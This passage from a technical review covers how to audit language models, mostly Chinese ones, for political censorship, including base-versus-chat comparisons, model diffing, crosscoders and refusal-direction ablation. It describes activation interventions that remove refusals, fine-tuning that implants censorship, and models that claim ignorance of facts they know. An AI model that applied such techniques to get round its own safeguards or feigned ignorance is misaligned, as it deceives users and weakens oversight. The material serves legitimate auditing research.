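| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | +41.2 | −8.1 |
| Qwen-3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | +42.5 | −10.3 |

All four models were much more favourable to China in Chinese. The American models also became slightly more positive about US issues, so a little of their change may come from a more positive tone in Chinese overall.

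The average change on China issues was 26 points for the American models and 42 for the Chinese ones. If the American figure is what any developer would inherit from Chinese text, inheritance would account for roughly 60 percent of the change in the Chinese models. This estimate is rough, because the changes in the two American models differ by a factor of two and Chinese companies may train on more mainland text. Still, it gives reason not to attribute all of a Chinese model's slant to its developer.

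### Signs of each source and their exceptions

Slant that varies with the language of the prompt is the best-supported sign that the slant was inherited. In the Llama experiment, scripted news affected answers in Chinese most. It also affected answers in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some characters or other tokens with Chinese. It had some effect on answers in English too.

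But the effects of post-training can also vary by language. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* cites a study of chatbot safeguards in which Google's chatbot followed Russian information controls more closely in Russian than in other languages. Web search may also cause differences between languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that eight of 11 chatbots were far more likely to repeat false claims in Mandarin than in English. One of them, from the French company Mistral, confirmed a false story about a petition in Taiwan and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. An auditor should therefore turn off web search before testing for inherited slant.

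A slant is also more likely to be inherited when models from many developers share it, since companies often train on the same web pages but do their post-training separately. The nine models in *Model Audit* come from five companies, four of them American. American models have political restrictions of their own, but their makers have no obvious reason to train them to favour Beijing only in Chinese.

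Agreement between models from different companies is weaker evidence of inherited slant if the companies answer to the same regulator. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* describes a NewsGuard audit in which models from five Chinese companies repeated or failed to correct pro-China falsehoods 60 percent of the time. Chinese regulation could explain that agreement just as well as shared training text could. The auditor should look for agreement between companies in different countries, and check that none of the models was trained on another's answers.

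Slant confined to one developer's models suggests that the developer trained it in, but a company with an unusual collection of text could also produce such a model by accident. In the Llama experiment, for example, the version trained on scripted news was more slanted than the others, although all of them had the same post-training.

The range of slanted topics may help distinguish inherited slant from trained slant. A model that inherited its slant should show it on most subjects that the source covers, while training against a list of forbidden questions might affect a narrower range. In Chinese, several of the Western models that Waight and colleagues tested were more favourable to Russia and North Korea as well as China. DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable than GPT-4o to all three countries and less favourable to the United States, Britain and Germany. That breadth is consistent with inheritance,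 but the effects of post-training on a few political topics could also spread to related ones.

A strong slant in every language suggests that the developer trained it in, because English training data contains plenty of criticism of the Chinese government. Comparing a model's Chinese answers with its English ones would miss this kind of slant. In *Model Audit*, the judges preferred DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China to its English ones only 59 percent of the time, which makes the model look almost neutral. The gap is small because the English answers already praise China's "whole-process people's democracy".

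*Cross-Model Audit* avoids the problem by comparing different models in the same language. It uses a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength *s* and estimates the chance that A beats B as

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

V4 Pro's strength on questions about China was about 40 times the average, so a judge should find its answer more favourable than an average model's about 98 percent of the time (40/41).

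Even this doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained the slant in after pretraining. The company could have pretrained the model on a great deal of state media written in English or translated into it, and Chinese text can affect English answers too. Trained behaviour can also vary between languages. DeepSeek-R1 censored far fewer of Naseh and colleagues' questions in Farsi than in Chinese.

Giving the same reply to very different questions is a good sign of training, because a model is unlikely to learn to do that from news articles. A repeated phrase within an answer is weaker evidence, because state media repeat their own phrases and models memorise some of them word for word.

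The auditor can search public text for the model's wording and check which questions produce it. An inherited phrase such as "whole-process people's democracy" should appear mainly in answers about the political system. If it also appears when someone asks for the date of an arrest, training is the more likely source. Finding the phrase in state media doesn't rule out training, since a developer who writes approved answers may copy them from the same articles.

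## Comparing a model before and after post-training

In a released model, a phrase that the developer put into approved answers looks the same as one learned from web pages, but the model learned them at different times. If the developer has also published the base model, the most direct way to date an omission is to test both versions on the same fact. If the base model gives the true answer a high probability, it must have learned that answer in pretraining. If the released model gives the same answer a low probability, post-training changed how the model expresses it.

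### Measuring the change

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so an auditor can measure how close it is to stating a fact even if it never does. The auditor writes a sentence that stops just before the fact, such as "Liu Xiaobo helped to write the manifesto known as", and multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in "Charter 08". The calculation then compares the two versions of the model on target facts and on matched controls:

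excess change = (average change in log-probability on target facts) − (average change in log-probability on controls)

These numbers are invented, and each fact in a row has the same probability:

| | Base model | Released model | Change in natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 |
| Matched controls | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.29 |

The excess change is −3.00 + 0.29 = −2.71. Since e^−2.71 is about 1/15, the true answers on the target topic are about 15 times less likely than we would expect from the controls.

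A single fact can distort the average change in log-probability. If the probabilities of 19 out of 20 facts don't change and the other falls from 0.40 to one in a million, the average natural log-probability drops by 0.65, about the same as if post-training had nearly halved the probability of every fact. The auditor should report the median change too.

Supplying the start of the sentence also removes the model's chance to refuse, so the auditor should ask the released model the question directly as well and count how many of its answers state the fact.

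| Base model, opening supplied | Released model, plain question | Released model, opening supplied | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | Post-training taught the model to refuse or deflect |
| High | Low | Low | Post-training made the fact itself less likely, by rewarding false answers or by unlearning |
| Low | Low | Low | The fact was missing or hard to recall before post-training |
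| High | High | High | Nothing in the weights hides the fact, so a service-layer filter is worth checking |

### Why the two versions are hard to compare

The auditor may not have a usable base model, because some developers never publish one and the largest are expensive to run. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), for example, covers only the instruction-tuned version of Llama 405B because no hosting service available to the researchers offered the base model. The auditor can substitute another model with the same ancestor, as in the crawl of three Llama-based models, but the comparison then shows only what one developer's training added.

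A published base model may also have already had some of the training the auditor wants to exclude. Developers can mix sample questions and answers into pretraining data, and web pages now contain many replies written by chatbots. A base model could learn a stock refusal about Tiananmen from either source. The comparison would then show little change, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the facts were missing from the training data. To check for this, the auditor can have the base model continue a chat transcript and an encyclopedia article about the same event. If it refuses in the transcript but states the facts in the article, it has learned both.

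Post-training usually involves several steps. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes how DeepSeek made V4 Flash by training a separate specialist model for each domain, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, and merging the specialists into one model. Comparing the model from before post-training with the final one can't show which step produced an omission.

Prompts for chat models also need markers that separate the user's words from the model's, while prompts for base models don't. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) deals with this problem in studying why models agree with a user's stated opinion. The researchers couldn't use "I believe the answer is" with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, because models learn only in post-training that "I" means the user. They rewrote the prompts without pronouns and used the new wording on both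 the base and chat models. They found that post-training had barely changed how the model retrieves answers but had strengthened the components that carry the user's opinion.

A censorship audit can use this design by testing the released model with and without its chat markers. If the model outputs the facts only when the markers are absent, the suppression depends on the chat format.

Post-training also makes models more decisive. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, the base version of Llama 70B gave "yes" an average probability of 55 percent, with a standard deviation of 9 points across 1,222 questions. The chat version averaged 50 percent with a standard deviation of 41 points, because many of its probabilities were close to 0 or 100 percent. The base version of another model, OLMo, answered "no" to every question, which reflects a bias toward that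 answer rather than knowledge.

Post-training can create a false sign of suppression by making a model more confident. Suppose it triples the log-odds of every answer to a yes-or-no question. A true answer with a probability of 0.60 rises to 0.77, and one with 0.40 falls to 0.23. If the controls started at 0.60 and the target facts at 0.40, the change in log-probability would be 0.81 lower for the target facts than for the controls, even though no one trained the model on the topic. Controls should therefore match the target facts in both the probability the base model gives them and how often they appear in text. It also helps to check whether the answers changed order, because greater confidence alone wouldn't move a false answer ahead of a true one.

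### Slant that appears after pretraining

The same comparison can show when a model acquired a slant. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) places the base and chat versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale derived from surveys of American voters. The base models were near the political centre, except that Llama leaned Democratic on the 2022 survey. All three chat versions were close to the position of strong Democrats. The researchers conclude that post-training introduced or greatly amplified the slant.

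Some of the apparent neutrality could be indecision, since a base model that gives "yes" and "no" similar probabilities will score near the centre whatever its training text contained. Still, the three models come from developers in the United Arab Emirates, the United States and China. Agreement between models from different countries can therefore come from similar post-training as well as from shared text, so it is a less reliable sign of inherited slant.

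Examining a model's internals doesn't always make the comparison easier. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) examines features, which are patterns of activation that tend to occur with a particular kind of content. Across 84 prompts, five political features, including one for attacks on Joe Biden, were sometimes active in a base model but never in its chat version. However, the number of different features active on those prompts also fell 65 percent, from 706 to 244, so the inactivity of these five is weak evidence that post-training targeted politics.

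### Reading the difference between two checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Model diffing compares the activations of two checkpoints on the same text, which can reveal changes the auditor hadn't thought to ask about.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals. Each model had been fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or hiding a secret word. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated the difference into related words, and also added a magnified copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated prompts. When they asked the baking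 model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with this copy added, it wrote something like a cake recipe.

An AI agent that received these results and could send five prompts to the models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning 91 percent of the time. Without the results, an agent succeeded only 39 percent of the time, even with 50 prompts. The method also worked when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the base model instead of the chat model they had fine-tuned. This is useful for audits because outsiders seldom have the checkpoint from just before the suspicious training.

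Minder and colleagues raise the main objection themselves: all the training examples for such a model share one subject, so the model learns to keep that subject active even on unrelated text. Mixing in ordinary web text weakened the traces. When the mix had equal amounts of web text and training examples, the agents' average scores fell below the level for identifying the subject. Ordinary chat training left few traces or none. Casademunt and colleagues likewise warn that artificial test models may be easy to read for reasons unrelated to the method, which is one reason they studied Chinese models that companies had released.

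Censorship training can work with a far smaller share of censored examples than any of these mixtures contained. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 examples of worked reasoning plus 30 of DeepSeek-R1's censored answers about Taiwan, which made up 3 percent of the training set. The model then censored 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell. So finding no readable trace in a commercial model is weak evidence that no one trained it to avoid a topic.

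The experiment also shows how post-training could censor a model by accident. A company that collected reasoning examples from R1 and overlooked a few dozen answers about Taiwan might get the same result. Qwen may have been unusually easy to influence, because its developer had already trained it to handle such topics carefully.

Diffing has produced mixed evidence on released Chinese models. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a reference model to imitate each suspect model on ordinary prompts, then measured how much further apart the two were on politically sensitive questions about China. For Qwen2.5, the gap was 4 to 5 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and it did not increase on similar but less sensitive prompts. For DeepSeek-7B, the gap was only 1 to 2 standard deviations above the average. The gap between a Llama 2 model and its own base did not jump on the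 Chinese topics.

Haselhorst and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training, but this is a little uncertain. They write that the reference models for the Chinese suspect models came from the same family but were not direct ancestors, so part of the difference could come from other ways the models differ.

### Comparing separately trained models

When no base model is available, an auditor can compare the suspect model with an unrelated one. The two models' activations don't correspond number by number, so researchers train a crosscoder, which describes both models' activations with a single dictionary of features. Each feature has one direction in the first model's activations and another in the second's. An ordinary crosscoder tends to find features that the models share, because those help it describe both.

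Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, changed the design by reserving part of the dictionary for each model:

- model A's activations ≈ shared features + features reserved for A
- model B's activations ≈ shared features + features reserved for B

They trained this version on 100 million matched tokens from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, half from web pages and half from chats. One of the features reserved for Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening this feature made Qwen write propaganda, and reversing it produced a more truthful answer. Qwen also had narrower features for the Party's positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad, and Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism.

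Jiralerspong and Bricken checked the Party feature in several ways:

- **Whether it belongs only to Qwen.** They trained a separate linear map between the two models and used it to carry the feature into Llama. An AI judge compared the effects in both models, and the feature got the highest possible score for exclusivity.
- **Whether it changes answers.** On 30 prompts, strengthening it made Qwen's answers much more favourable to the Party and reversing it made them less so. It had almost no effect in Llama.
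- **Whether it is really about China.** With prompts about other countries, Qwen still began to write about the Chinese Communist Party, so the feature doesn't represent propaganda in general.
- **Whether it reappears.** It turned up in all five training runs, which varied the random starting point or the share of the dictionary reserved for each model. The narrower Chinese features appeared in only two or three.

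These checks make it very likely that Qwen3-8B has a distinct internal switch for the Party's positions. They don't show where it came from, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about that. Qwen and Llama differ in both pretraining text and post-training, so either could be the source. Llama may also know just as much about the Party's positions as Qwen but represent them differently.

Most of the features that the method assigned to one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers picked out the political features from automatic descriptions, and already expected them from earlier work on censorship. They also found a less expected feature in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

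They found a similar Party feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and describe this as a replication. But DeepSeek built that model from a Qwen3 model, so the feature could come from their shared pretraining. Running a crosscoder on Qwen's base and chat versions would better test where the feature came from, but in preliminary trials the method worked poorly on such similar models. An intervention within one model, such as Frank's deletion of a political direction, can show what a feature does but not when the model acquired it.

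### Training the censorship out of DeepSeek-R1

An auditor can also learn from how other companies modify a published model. Perplexity's *R1 1776* presents a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the company trained further to remove the Chinese Communist Party's censorship. According to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, human experts first identified about 300 censored topics. Perplexity used these to build a classifier that recognises sensitive questions in several languages, then searched for real users' prompts that triggered it. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1* reports that the company collected 40,000 prompts, along with factual responses.

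Perplexity used human reviewers and AI judges to test its post-trained model on more than 1,000 sensitive examples. It also found that the model was as good at mathematics and reasoning as before. Naseh and colleagues ran their 10,030 questions through Perplexity's service and found no censored answers.

R1 1776 shows that further training can remove the refusals and stock replies without obvious damage. It is much weaker evidence that R1 already knew the facts, because the new training material contained factual answers on the same topics. An auditor would have to test R1 1776 on facts that weren't in that material to establish this. Casademunt and colleagues provide better evidence because they elicited the facts from a later version of R1 without retraining it.

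R1 1776 may be less accurate than R1, the model it came from. Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare R1 1776's answers with uncensored answers from R1, and it rated R1's as more factual 58 percent of the time. In one case, R1 1776 wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in 1989 and a co-author of Charter 08, while R1 avoided both mistakes. GPT-4.1 could be wrong in other cases, but an uncensored version of a model isn't a safe source for the list of true facts.

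### What a distilled model inherits

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the output of a teacher model. DeepSeek made six smaller models this way by training Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 samples. Naseh and colleagues found that none of the six censored more than 0.30 percent of the questions that R1 had censored. The Qwen-based students censored only slightly more than the Llama-based ones, although Qwen is a Chinese model. The count covers refusals and stock replies, so it could miss an answer that includes normal reasoning but still slants the facts.

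Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the larger Llama-based student makes fewer false statements than R1 because it started from an uncensored Llama model. This explanation is plausible, and it limits what the result can show about R1, because Llama had learned about Tiananmen in its own pretraining. The student could therefore answer correctly even if R1 had learned nothing about it.

In July 2026 the company CTGT published a test of whether a student model picks up its teacher's censorship from unrelated training data. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, describes the experiment in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. CTGT trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to solve finance problems, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher, and none of the training data concerned topics sensitive in China.

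CTGT then asked the models 152 pairs of questions, such as one about the Great Leap Forward paired with one about the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI judges from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores had a correlation of 0.948 with 96 human scores. On the main political questions, V4 Flash's answers were 45 points more evasive about China than about the matched topics. Gorlla reports that every student stayed within one point of the model it started from.

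The published figures differ slightly. Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, a software vendor's article, gives a gap of +0.43 points for gpt-oss-120b before training and −1.39 after training with DeepSeek as the teacher. Even so, this change of nearly two points is small and is away from censorship.

The result is less surprising than it sounds. According to Penligent, V4 Flash gave the student a short hint where it first went wrong, rather than a full answer to copy, and the training covered only about the next 100 tokens, which the student wrote itself. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) notes that biases can pass through unrelated material, but Gorlla says earlier research wouldn't predict that here because the teacher and student had different starting weights.

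CTGT has a commercial interest in whether distilled models inherit censorship. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that CTGT sells distilled models to businesses, and that some regulated companies hesitate to use models based on Chinese ones because they fear inherited censorship. CTGT says the models it sells don't use Chinese models, but a finding that censorship doesn't transfer could still widen its market. It has published its prompts, scoring rules and code, so others can check the work. Albergotti adds that the study covers only one pairing of models and doesn't explain why the censorship failed to transfer.

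CTGT plans to repeat the test with a Chinese teacher and a student based on Qwen. Using the teacher's own base model as the student, and training it on the finance material, would be more useful for finding out which stage of training caused an omission. If that student then described Tiananmen accurately, it must have learned the facts in the pretraining it shares with the teacher, and the teacher's omission would have to come from post-training.

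## Reading and changing internal activations

An auditor who has only the finished model can still examine its activations while it processes a question and change them to see how this affects the answer.

A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (4,096 numbers in Qwen3-8B). Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to sort these points into groups, such as points from sensitive questions and points from ordinary ones. A direction is a line through the space along which the two groups differ, and ablation removes the activations' component along that direction while the model runs.

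The most common way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, give the standard formula, which in simpler notation is

v = (μₛ − μ꜀) / ‖μₛ − μ꜀‖

Here μₛ is the average of the activations for the sensitive prompts, μ꜀ is the average for the control prompts, and ‖ ‖ is the length of the difference, so v has a length of 1. Frank then removes the direction with

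h′ = h − α(h·v)v

where h is the original list of activations, h′ is the changed one, h·v is how far h extends along v, and α is the strength of the intervention.

Suppose h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), so h·v is 3. With α = 1, h′ is (0, 4), and the component along v is gone. Any strength α above 1 reverses that component instead of just deleting it. With α = 8, h′ is (−21, 4), so the component points the other way and is seven times as large.

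### Why perfect probe accuracy means little

Frank trained probes on 24 politically sensitive questions and 24 controls. In all nine models, and at every layer tested, the probes told the two groups apart with 100 percent accuracy. But probes also reached 100 percent when separating questions about food from questions about technology, and when Frank shuffled the political labels at random. With 4,096 numbers per question and only 48 questions, a classifier can find a rule that fits almost any labelling.

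Accuracy on topics left out of a probe's training is more informative. Frank trained each probe on five of six sensitive topics, such as Tibet and Hong Kong, and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy at each model's best layer ranged from 93.8 to 100 percent across eight models. In a similar test with shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, the chance level.

Choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates the accuracy of some models. When averaged over a range of layers fixed in advance, GLM-4's accuracy falls from 94.8 to 78.8 percent and Phi-4-mini's from 99.0 to 83.3 percent. The controls also concerned subjects unrelated to the Party, so a probe might have succeeded partly by recognising that a question was about China. Uncontroversial questions about China, such as ones about its railways, would be a stricter control.

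Even a probe that passes this test isn't evidence of censorship. The probe on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini did as well at its best layer as the probes on most of the Chinese models. Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, also represents political content distinctly, but it refused none of the English political questions and only about 6 percent of the Chinese ones. A model trained on a wide range of text will represent political questions differently from other questions, whether or not anyone taught it to avoid them.

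### What happened when Frank removed the political direction

An auditor has to change a direction to find out whether it affects the answers. Frank did this in GLM-4, Phi-4-mini and a small DeepSeek-R1 model, and human coders classified 32 answers from before the change and 32 from after it. None of the 64 answers described the wrong event. Frank concludes that removing the direction removes the censorship and lets the models answer accurately.

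The counts support a weaker conclusion, that the intervention did no obvious harm. Accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32 and partly factual ones from 5 to 7, while evasive answers fell from 6 to 4. The models were already answering many of these questions, so the experiment had little censorship to remove and is poor evidence that the intervention brought out hidden knowledge.

Qwen3-8B censors much more, and its answers changed greatly. The table compares removing the political direction with removing a safety direction, which Frank derived from harmful and harmless requests.

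| Type of answer from Qwen3-8B | Political direction removed (96 answers) | Safety direction removed (48 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
| Wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| Generic filler | 14% | 2% |
| Garbled | 19% | 15% |
| Refusal or evasion | 1% | 58% |
| Partly factual | 0% | 13% |
| Accurate | 1% | 0% |

The model substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen and Waterloo for the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period in the 1950s when Mao invited criticism of the Party. Frank says 72 percent of the answers had a wrong event or date, but those two categories add up to 59 percent. The total comes close to 72 only if it includes generic filler.

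### Entangled knowledge or damage from the method?

Frank argues that Qwen3-8B's facts are entangled with the sensitivity signal, mainly because removing the safety direction from the same model produced no wrong events.

That comparison is a weak test. The safety direction came from requests about subjects such as hacking and violence, so it would contain little information about which historical event a question concerned, while the political direction contained much more. Frank says the direction that eliminated Qwen's refusals came from Tiananmen prompts alone, and the difference between those prompts and the controls includes the topic itself. Removing that direction could make any model lose track of the event, however it stores its knowledge.

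The strength of the intervention is another reason for doubt. Frank tried values of α from 2 to 20, which multiply the component along the political direction by −1 to −19, and the table combines answers from across that range. Frank reports that most refusals persisted at α = 2 and that the text became less coherent at α = 20, so some of the wrong answers may come from pushing the model into a state it never reaches in normal use.

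To guard against side effects, Frank first removed any part of the direction that it shared with mathematics, coding, reasoning, writing or safety, but did not do the same for historical knowledge.

The facts do seem recoverable, since reversing the Party feature in the crosscoder study of Qwen3-8B produced a more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square. Frank's direction therefore seems to mix the topic with the censorship, but a more precise intervention can separate them, at least on that question.

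An auditor could test this by deriving a direction from questions about an event that no one censors, such as Pearl Harbor, and removing it at the same strength. If the model then described some other battle, the wrong events in Frank's experiment would be weak evidence of censorship. Frank's explanation would look much stronger if the model still described Pearl Harbor correctly. The auditor should also test α = 1 and check that the model can still answer ordinary questions about Chinese history.

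### Control directions, transfer and stability

Frank also removed directions for sentiment and formality, and a random direction, at six layers in each of five models. These removals changed the refusal rate by at most 2.8 to 8.3 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas Frank reports that removing the political direction eliminated refusals in every model.

This contrast is meaningful only if the model refused enough questions to begin with. DeepSeek-R1 initially refused two of 48, and one control direction changed that count by two. Qwen3-8B is a better test because it refused 17 of 72. But the strong result depends on a direction derived from a single topic. A direction derived from eight topics reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals by only about four, while the largest control effect was two.

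A random direction is also too weak a control, because removing it changes the activations very little. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical activation vector's component along a random direction is only about 1/64 of the vector's length. A fairer control would change the activations by as much as the political intervention does.

Qwen3-8B's political direction had no effect when Frank transferred it to GLM-4. GLM-4 refused five of 48 questions before the transfer and four afterwards, and the two models' own directions were almost exactly perpendicular. Frank takes this as evidence that the models learned independent representations of the same concept. They may have, but the activation dimensions of two separately trained models don't correspond, so a copied direction would probably fail even if both models worked the same way. An auditor therefore has to derive a new direction for each model.

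The stability of a direction may be a more useful clue. Frank repeatedly drew new samples from the 48 questions, recalculated the direction, and measured its cosine with the original, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The cosine was above 0.95 in Qwen3-8B and two Qwen3.5 models, all of which strongly promote the Party's account. It was 0.58 to 0.83 in Phi-4 and 0.55 to 0.80 in GLM-4, neither of which does. Frank suggests that censorship training creates a well-defined signal. That is plausible, but all three models with stable directions are Qwen models, so something else about Qwen could be the cause.

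### From recognising a topic to refusing it

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) looked for the parts of a model that turn recognition of a topic into a refusal. It examined attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads.

Frank swapped the activations of one attention head at a time between paired sensitive and control questions, and measured how likely the model was to give the ordinary answer to the control question. This answer was less likely after the sensitive question. One head in layer 17 had the clearest effect in both directions. Replacing its activations on the sensitive question with those from the control question closed 1.13 percent of the gap, and the opposite swap reproduced 0.34 percent of it. These effects are small, but randomly rearranging the signs of the results 10,000 times never produced a combined effect as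 large.

Switching this head off also weakened the push towards refusal from five of the six later heads that Frank tested. Frank describes the head as a gate that triggers a wider process, and found a similar arrangement in Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B. The search covered only ten heads in Qwen, so others could matter as much. The gate ranked 292nd on a simpler measure, how strongly each head directly pushes the output towards refusal.

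The clearest evidence that the political direction affects refusals comes from changing its strength gradually. Frank added or subtracted increasing amounts of it in the layers where the model recognises the topic. Subtracting more of it steadily lowered Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on Tiananmen questions from 100 percent to zero. A gradual response is harder to explain as an accident than a single before-and-after difference.

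But it rests on eight Tiananmen questions. The unaltered model refused only nine of the 120 political questions in the set. AI judges labelled the answers, and a human check of a sample suggested that they had missed refusals. Correcting for this raised Qwen's estimated overall refusal rate from 4.7 to 7.9 percent, but the check was too small to validate the rate at each strength. The judges also sorted the answers into finer categories, and the results suggested that evasive or factual answers replaced the refusals. Frank treats this result as exploratory because the human check covered only whether the model refused.

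An effect on the activations doesn't guarantee an effect on the answers. Human coders checked this with harmful requests to Phi-4-mini. The model refused all 33 before any change and 32 with its gate switched off. Disabling ten heads across several layers reduced refusals to 8. In Gemma, disabling a larger group of heads only reduced refusals from 30 of 30 to 29. An auditor should read the answers after every intervention rather than rely on an internal score.

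### Separating political refusals from safety refusals

General safety training can cause political refusals, and researchers can check for this by examining activations. In his March study, Frank compared each model's political direction with its safety direction. The two were nearly perpendicular in four of the five models, which suggests that these models represent political sensitivity and harmfulness separately.

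Such comparisons need many examples. With eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, the cosine for Yi was 0.83, which suggested that the two directions were nearly the same. With 120 pairs, it was 0.06. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs. The choice of political questions also matters. GLM-4's cosine in an early layer was 0.93 with one set and 0.16 with another.

García-Ferrero and colleagues tried to remove political refusals while keeping other refusals. They tested Qwen models on 340 political questions and 100 harmful requests. An AI judge counted an answer as a refusal even if it only deflected the question or repeated the government's line.

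Besides the plain difference of averages, they used an adjusted direction that gives more weight to prompts the model clearly refuses or clearly answers, and less weight to dimensions in which ordinary prompts vary a lot. They calculated it from a wider range of prompts, including mathematics and casual conversation.

| Model | Direction | Political questions refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
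| 80 billion parameters | Difference of averages | 92% → 33% | 99% → 81% |
| 80 billion parameters | Adjusted | 92% → 24% | 99% → 99% |
| 4 billion, with reasoning | Adjusted | 81% → 35% | 98% → 78% |
| 4 billion, without reasoning | Adjusted | 89% → 33% | 99% → 55% |

The adjusted direction worked almost perfectly in the largest model. If general safety training had caused all of that model's political refusals, removing them should have weakened its other refusals too. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that small models represent all kinds of refusal in much the same way, while large models represent them separately.

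The result in the largest model may be partly luck. The researchers tried eight combinations of method and data on that model. Three besides the successful one brought political refusals below 35 percent, but refusals of harmful requests fell to between 81 and 84 percent. The successful combination lowered the model's score on an engineering test from 77 to 68 percent. The result would be more convincing if the same settings worked on another large model without further adjustment.

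The direction wasn't specific to China, either. Adding it instead of subtracting it raised the model's refusal rate on questions about politics around the world from 25 percent to as much as 72 percent, and modestly increased refusals on general prompts. The direction may represent politics in general, and both Chinese censorship training and ordinary caution about elections could use it.

García-Ferrero and colleagues measured refusals rather than the truth of the answers. They report that the models knew a good deal about the censored topics, including several points of view, but an auditor would need to count specific facts to establish this. They also point out that changing activations can't add information that was missing from the training data.

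### Signals that a name is familiar

Some activations show whether a model recognises a name, which may help to tell a real gap in knowledge from a false claim of ignorance. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such activations in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

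They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then looked for features that were active almost only on known items or almost only on unknown ones.

The best features worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent *20 Angry Men*. The "unknown" features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training.

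These features affect what a model says. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model declined nearly every question, including one about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it made up facts about an invented player. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model says that it can't answer, but features for familiar names inhibit that response. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, whom the researchers had invented, until they activated its signals for familiarity.

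A censored model might therefore show the unusual combination of an active signal for a familiar name and a response denying any information about that person. In an invented example, an auditor tests a model on the names of 50 Chinese dissidents and 50 activists from other countries who appear about as often in public text. The signal is active for 40 people in each group, but the model's responses deny knowledge of 30 of the 40 familiar dissidents and 4 of the 40 familiar foreign activists. This gap would be hard to explain by missing data, because the signal is active equally often for both groups.

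| Signal | Reply | Most likely explanation | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Claims not to know | Trained suppression | The model knows the name but not the fact |
| Familiar | Gives false facts | Trained falsehood, or a guess | The signal wrongly turned off the default refusal |
| Unfamiliar | Claims not to know | A real gap | Unlearning that imitates a gap |
| Unfamiliar | Gives false facts | A guess | An unusual spelling hid a name that the model knows |

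The most common mistake would be to assume that a model that recognises a name also knows the relevant fact. Lindsey and colleagues found that a familiar name, such as AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's, can turn off the default refusal even when the model doesn't know the answer. A model trained on filtered data could recognise Liu Xiaobo's name from passing mentions and still know nothing about Charter 08.

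A signal of unfamiliarity can also mislead, because one of the unlearning methods described earlier makes a model's activations resemble those for questions it really can't answer. The model could therefore lose the signal of familiarity along with the answer. The auditor must also use uncontroversial names to identify the features, because Ferrando and colleagues defined "known" by correct answers, and a dissident whom the model always lies about would count as unknown. Their four categories didn't include protests or massacres, so the method needs testing on ordinary historical events before an auditor applies it to censored ones.

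### Lie detectors

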